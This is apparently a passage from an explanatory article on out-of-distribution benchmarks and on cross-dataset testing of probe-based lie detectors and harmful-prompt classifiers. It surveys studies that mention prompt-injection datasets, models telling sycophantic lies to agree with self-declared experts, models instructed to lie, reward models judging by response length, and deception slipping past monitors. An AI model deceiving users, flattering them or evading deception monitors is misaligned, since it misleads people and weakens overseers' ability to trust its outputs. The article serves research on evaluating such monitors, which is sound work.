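The two dog apps illustrate what "sufficiently" means. In the city, leashes still predicted dogs well enough for the leash app to beat the shape app. In a place where leashes are right 80% of the time, the leash app would do worse than the shape app, which is right 87% of the time. The correlation between leashes and dogs is still positive there, but weak enough that a model would do better by ignoring it.

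Accuracy on the line disappears when the condition holds, so Salaudeen and colleagues treat its presence as a warning that the condition may not hold. They found this pattern in most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without it and to avoid averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide the few that matter.

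Few benchmarks meet the condition. Colored MNIST does so by design, because the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. Camelyon17 is less clear. Miller and colleagues found no linear trend on it, but the OODSelect study by Salaudeen and colleagues found strong positive correlations at two of its hospitals. Whether a benchmark appears to meet the condition can evidently depend on which models researchers plot. For future benchmarks, the misspecification paper suggests looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, that can break long-standing correlations.

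There are good reasons to keep the other benchmarks. If a shortcut works in every hospital that will use a model, it does no harm there. Many researchers interpret accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, and if they are right, a benchmark full of reversed correlations would test for a rare problem. The OODSelect results partly counter this argument, because an overall rising trend can hide examples on which the trend reverses, though these were usually a minority. Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. Koh and colleagues set out to cover shifts that arise in real use, whether or not those shifts break a shortcut.

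The lack of a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is also weak evidence that a benchmark is good. Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy data can help break this trend too, so a researcher who chose benchmarks because they lacked it could end up with badly labelled ones.

A method that succeeds on a benchmark that meets the condition also may not succeed on other datasets. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the method IRM, which is designed to ignore unstable correlations, scored 60.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. On CelebA it did worse than ordinary training (85.4% against 87.2%), and on a third dataset with correlation shift the difference was within the error bars.

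The argument is most convincing as a limit on what researchers may claim. A good score on a benchmark with accuracy on the line doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts, though it can still be a fair estimate of how well the model will do at a new hospital.

### Methods that fit the benchmark

Once the construction of a shift is public, people can design methods around it. This happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about pictures, built so that each type of question has a different distribution of answers in training and testing. For example, "yes" may usually be right for one type of question in training but usually wrong in testing.

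In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues found that most published methods for VQA-CP relied on knowing that the common answers in training are reversed in the test. Many in effect inverted the training answers. If "yes" is right for 90% of one type of question in training and 10% in the test, a program that always answers "no" scores 90% on those questions without using the pictures. They also found that a method that produced random answers could beat the best published results on some types of question. That method would have failed on any dataset where the answers hadn't been reversed.

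An arbitrary pair of datasets gives researchers less to exploit than a systematic benchmark does, because nobody designed the difference between the two datasets. Researchers can still adapt their methods to a popular target dataset by testing on it repeatedly.

Using test data to choose between versions of a model causes a related problem, because the resulting scores depend on information that nobody would have about a new place. Ye and colleagues did this openly for Colored MNIST and CelebA, because a shortcut makes accuracy on the training domains a misleading guide. WILDS provides a separate validation set for making this choice, drawn from further domains such as a third group of cameras. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) adds that pretrained networks can also leak information about the test data, the problem that DomainBed-OOP addresses. It recommends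 pretraining without labels and testing each trained model on several domains.

Differences in how researchers choose and tune their models can be enough to create apparent progress. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a training method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. They built DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven collections of images under the same conditions, with three selection rules. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on every collection. Koh and colleagues similarly found that specialised methods clearly helped on only one of the ten datasets in WILDS, a collection of toxic comments.

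This result has two possible explanations. The specialised methods may not work, in which case their earlier success came from unequal tuning, or the collections may not contain the shifts that the methods are meant to handle, as *OoD-Bench* and the misspecification argument suggest. DomainBed's scores fit either explanation, so they are better evidence against the earlier claims of progress than against the methods.

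Even advice on selecting models differs between benchmarks. On DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better out-of-distribution results by selecting models on in-distribution data, while on WILDS, Koh and colleagues did as well or better with a separate out-of-distribution validation set. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may matter. WILDS tends to have many similar domains, while DomainBed has a few that can be very different, such as cartoons and photographs.

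*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026) extended this kind of standard comparison to models that combine several input types, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares nine methods on six datasets and six combinations of inputs, using the same networks, data splits, tuning and selection rules for every method. It also tests corrupted inputs, missing inputs and trustworthiness, which earlier evaluations in this area had left out. These tests matter because a model that recognises cooking mostly by its sound might do well in every new kitchen but poorly when a microphone fails.

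### Choosing a design

No design is best on every count. The entries for cost assume that the researcher starts from existing public data where possible.

| Design | Control | Realism | Cost | Ease of interpreting a drop | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset pair | Low; inputs, labels and difficulty can all change | High if the target resembles a planned use, otherwise doubtful | Low, but a reference score needs labelled target data | Hard without a reference score and a check of the labels | The model loses this much between these two datasets |
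| Altered inputs | High; the object and its label stay the same | Usually low | Low | Easy, unless the alteration hides the object | The model is or isn't sensitive to these particular alterations |
| Attribute split | High for the chosen attribute; others may change with it | Moderate | Low if someone has recorded the attribute, otherwise high | Fairly easy | The model does or doesn't cope with new or rare values of this attribute |
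| Real-domain split | Moderate; the origin of the data is known, the cause of the difference often isn't | High | High; it needs records from many hospitals, cameras or users | Moderate, and easier with a reference score | The model will probably score about this well on similar new domains |

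## Cross-dataset tests of lie detectors and harmful-prompt classifiers

Companies that deploy language models want to detect when a user's prompt is an attack and when a model's answer is a lie. Classifiers built for this will have to handle attacks and lies unlike any their developers collected, so researchers often test them on datasets left out of training. Misreading the results can be harmful, because people would rely on a lie detector most when they can't check the answers themselves, so they might not notice that it had failed.

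### Linear probes and AUROC

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes one such list as its input. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A researcher builds a lie detector by choosing its weights so that known lies score high and honest answers score low, without changing the language model. The weights define a *direction* in the space of activations. A "truth direction" is one along which true and false statements separate.

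The usual metric is AUROC, called AUC in the glaucoma tests. It is the chance that a positive example, such as a lie, scores above a negative one. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe detects something relevant but ranks the examples backwards. Reversing the sign of every weight would raise an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.72.

### Harmful prompts from 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collects 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contain attacks, such as requests for dangerous instructions or emails with hidden commands for an AI assistant, and others contain harmless text, such as Enron office emails. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and evaluated them in three ways.

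| Evaluation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Held-out test examples from the same sources | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts and divides them into five parts. Each part serves once as the test set while the probe trains on the other four, so the probe has nearly always seen other prompts from the same dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out tests the probe on a dataset excluded from training and repeats this for every dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 rounds. Between five-fold cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out, the probe's AUROC (the share of attack–harmless pairs it ranks in the right order) fell from 0.996 to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

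A test on a single pair of datasets can fail because the source is narrow or the target is odd. Here each probe trained on 16 varied datasets, and there were 17 targets, so neither explanation can easily account for the whole result. The separate scores also show that transfer was uneven. Probes using Llama's activations detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, one of the left-out datasets, while probes using a small Qwen model's activations detected none.

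Six of the datasets came with official test sets, which allow a closer comparison.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

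The third column is a rough reference score. It suggests that deepset is hard in itself, since the probe did little better on it after training on similar prompts. But deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so the 2.5-point difference is about three prompts. The two accuracy columns also use different samples of prompts.

The reference score is misleading for mosscap and Enron. Every Enron email is harmless, so a probe that recognised the format of these emails could score almost 100% on them without detecting attacks at all. Removing Enron from training removes both this shortcut and anything useful the probe learned from the emails, so the 17-point loss combines the two effects. The same shortcut could work on any of the 11 datasets, out of 17, that contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. It is feasible because a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same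 activations with 89% accuracy.

The jayavibhav and qualifire datasets each contain both attacks and benign prompts, so a classifier can't label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Accuracy still fell by 25 points on jayavibhav and 18 on qualifire, and the average loss over the five datasets with a real mixture was 12.5 points. Transfer evidently failed for other reasons too, which could include shortcuts within a dataset or different ideas of what counts as an attack. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can't separate these causes any better than testing on a single pair of datasets can. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused the drop. In a related probe, removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only about 0.001, because other features compensated.

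The scores also depend on which similar datasets remain in training when one is left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. Probes caught about 71% of the requests in the two datasets together when Fomin left out one at a time, but only about 45% when Fomin left out the whole category. Some harmless prompts appear word for word in several datasets, so a "left-out" dataset wasn't always entirely new to the probe.

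The figure of 0.912 has a further problem. AUROC requires both positive and negative examples, so it can't be computed for a dataset that contains only attacks. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 rounds. Pooling compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another, and the two probes' scores may be on somewhat different scales. This could lower the AUROC even if each probe ranked prompts well.

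A company that wants to use such a probe would learn more from the separate scores for each dataset. When Enron was left out of training, the probe falsely flagged about 17% of its emails. Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing overestimates real-world performance when the datasets share a methodology, and can overestimate or underestimate it when they don't represent real traffic.

### Do language models have a shared representation of truth?

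When a lie detector fails to transfer between datasets, researchers have drawn conclusions about the language model as well as the probe. If a probe trained on statements about geography can't recognise false statements about arithmetic, the model may represent truth differently in the two subjects. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether this happens.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a language model's activations to predict whether a second model would judge its answers correct. They used seven question-answering datasets. Three test general knowledge, with or without a supporting passage, and the others cover reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and longer maths problems. The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other small models gave similar results.

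Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred fairly well between the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but most other transfers failed. The *cosine similarity* between two probes' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was below 0.5 for most pairs. Pairs with a higher value tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). Performance also dropped substantially when probes were trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh. The researchers concluded that language models probably have several "geometries of truth" that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

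Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mostly used ready-made statements instead of a model's own answers. Their five basic datasets contain true and false claims about definitions, facts, logic and fiction, and right and wrong judgments about ethics. They added two kinds of lie:

- *Sycophantic lies*: the model first answers a science question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
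- *Expectation-inverted lies*: the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's expectations, so the researchers label it as the lie.

Probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among the five basic datasets but mostly failed between these and the two kinds of lie. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the basic datasets. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probes. Ying and colleagues concluded that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones, and that training on a single domain may just fail to find the general ones.

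### What failed transfer can show about the model

Ying and colleagues are right that failed transfer doesn't show that a general direction is absent. The leash app from the sunny town failed in a village without leashes because it relied on leashes, even though the photographs showed every dog's shape. A truth probe can likewise fail on other topics because it relies on a feature that works only for geography, even if the activations also contain one that works everywhere.

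The score of 0.28 is particularly weak evidence of absence. The same true statement counts as honest in the basic datasets and as a lie in the expectation-inverted one, which is a label-relation shift if we consider the statement without its prompt. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would learn the reversed labels when trained on the expectation-inverted dataset, and then score 0 on the basic datasets. We would therefore expect a score below chance if the probe had partly learned to recognise literal truth.

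The joint probe's success is also easy to overinterpret, because a joint probe can work even if the model represents truth separately in each subject. Suppose a model's activations are just two numbers. For geography statements, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is always 0. For arithmetic statements, the two numbers swap roles. A probe trained on geography uses only the first number, so it gives every arithmetic statement the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5 on arithmetic. But the sum of the two numbers is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so a probe trained on both subjects would learn to use the sum and classify every statement correctly.

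A joint probe therefore shows that one linear rule can separate true from false in all the domains tested, but not that the model uses a single representation of truth in all of them. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specialised ones. When they shifted a smaller model's activations along various truth directions, most of the specialised directions made it slightly favour correct answers, while the general direction did slight harm. This fits their suggestion, but the effects were small.

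Azizian and colleagues' results contain a similar pattern. A probe trained on all seven tasks performed almost as well as the task-specific probes, and adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly at right angles, because overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. That is plausible, and the two-number model behaves this way. But "irreconcilable" is too strong a word if one linear rule works almost as well as seven.

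Their geometric evidence is also weaker than it looks. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, but two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so values somewhat below 0.5 can indicate considerable overlap. The researchers also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different activations. This could happen even if the tasks share a signal. When many activations carry the same information, a probe trained this way can work with only a few of them, and those few may differ each time.

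Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer because it counts every dimension equally. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and weights in the other directions hardly affect the scores. They corrected for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √((wₐᵀΣwₐ)(w_bᵀΣw_b))

This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe b was trained on the target dataset and is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores closely follow b's will also do well. The formula helps explain transfer afterwards, but it can't be used to predict whether a detector will work on a new, unlabelled kind of lie, because there is no probe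 b for that data.

The two studies also measured different things. Azizian and colleagues' probes predicted whether a model had answered correctly, which they could do partly by detecting questions the model often gets wrong. Most of Ying and colleagues' statements were short claims that the researchers had scripted for the model. A model can be wrong without lying, so neither design isolates lie detection.

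For someone who wants to use a detector, the results on left-out tasks matter more than the dispute about representations. In Azizian and colleagues' tests, probes with an ordinary cut-off labelled 34% of wrong answers as correct on average when applied to a new task, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of the tests. Even if a better direction existed somewhere in the activations, that would be little help to someone relying on these probes. The joint probe in Ying and colleagues' study doesn't solve this problem, because its training data already included examples of the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies it was better at recognising. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may still evade detectors trained on broad data.

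### Six perfect scores

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether a lie detector carries over from one subject to another. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model, and 12 facts each from geography, science and history. The model answered honestly in one condition and lied in the other. Nyoma trained a linear probe on one subject at a time and tested it on each of the other two. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000.

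The result shows very little about lying because, as Nyoma points out, every lie followed a roleplay prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting the fiction game, or perhaps just the prompt's length. The source and target datasets covered different subjects but used the same template, so this shortcut works on both, like the shortcuts in question answering.

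Nyoma also tested a second kind of prompt, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within the same family of language models and 0.821 across families. These figures aren't directly comparable with the perfect scores, because the probes used a different representation of the activations. They are better evidence of transfer, since the wording changed, but both kinds of lying prompt still called for falsehoods, unlike the honest prompts.

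Prompt length remained a possible confound in some of the transfers between model families. When Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to make them as long as the lying ones, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, at 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Phi-3 seems to be unusually sensitive to the filler, so it is unclear whether the original probe had relied on length or the filler had disrupted the test.

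### When the label describes the prompt

Most such datasets label an example deceptive because the prompt told the model to lie, but the model doesn't always obey. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, checked this in a dataset of 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to give a false answer. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers, depending on model size, still contained the correct answer.

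Kumar then scored the probes separately on the two groups of supposed lies.

| Model | AUROC where the model lied | AUROC where it gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A probe that detected false answers should have scored about 0.5 on the second group, where both the "deceptive" and the honest answers were correct. The tested probe separated them almost perfectly, so it appears to have learned to recognise the instruction in the prompt. Kumar notes that it might also be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, which could be useful for monitoring. The data fit both explanations, but the first is simpler.

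The check for correct answers searched for the exact text of the reference answer, so it counted "World War II" as a lie when the reference was "WWII". Some examples are therefore in the wrong group, but these errors are unlikely to explain a score of 0.998 or more on the second group unless most of that group's answers were actually false.

This confound can remain however many times the dataset changes. If every source and target dataset uses instructions to produce its lies, a probe that detects those instructions can pass every test. A researcher has to check examples where the prompt and the answer don't match, such as true answers to prompts that ask for lies. The 90 city photographs where leashes gave the wrong answer distinguished the two dog apps in the same way.

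### Choosing pairs that reveal a wrong generalisation

An older benchmark, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), builds such disagreements into the test. It has 69 pairs of source and target datasets for *reward models*, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. In some pairs, the two datasets were meant only to be very different from each other. For example, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained on Python programming tasks was right on 84% of questions about US history.

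Clymer and colleagues call such results misleading, although they look like impressive generalisation. In both datasets, the better response also tends to look more like ordinary internet text. A model that preferred such responses would do well on both without judging whether they followed the instruction. Clymer and colleagues therefore designed other pairs of datasets to *probe* for a particular mistake, and selected 15 difficult pairs of both kinds for the GENIES benchmark.

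One of the 15 source-target pairs tests whether the model has learned to judge by length. The better response is always the shorter one in the source dataset, *alpaca_short*, and always the longer one in the target, *alpaca_long*. A model that learned to follow instructions should do well on both, while one that learned to prefer short responses would get everything right on the source and wrong on the target.

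The reward model relied on length, and still did when 10% of its training examples came from alpaca_long. For most other pairs, about 1% was enough to change how the model generalised. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the exceptions while still relying on length elsewhere.

The usual reference score may be misleading here, because a model trained on alpaca_long could learn the opposite shortcut and prefer long responses. For some targets, Clymer and colleagues made a second version without the misleading cue and used it to measure the model's capability. Their sycophancy test, for instance, has a version without the prompts that invite the model to flatter the user.

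Researchers could test lie detectors in the same way by training a probe on lies that follow long prompts and honest answers that follow short ones, then testing it on data where the lengths are reversed. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted data already work somewhat like this. A probe that learned literal truth from them should score 0 on the basic datasets, and one that learned to recognise violated expectations should score close to 1. The probe scored 0.28, which is nearer to the first prediction. However, probes trained on the basic datasets generally scored about 0.55 on the two special kinds of lie, which fits neither prediction well.

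A designed pair of datasets can expose only mistakes that someone has thought of. The 15 GENIES pairs also can't show how often reward models make such mistakes, because Clymer and colleagues chose pairs on which ordinary training generalised poorly.
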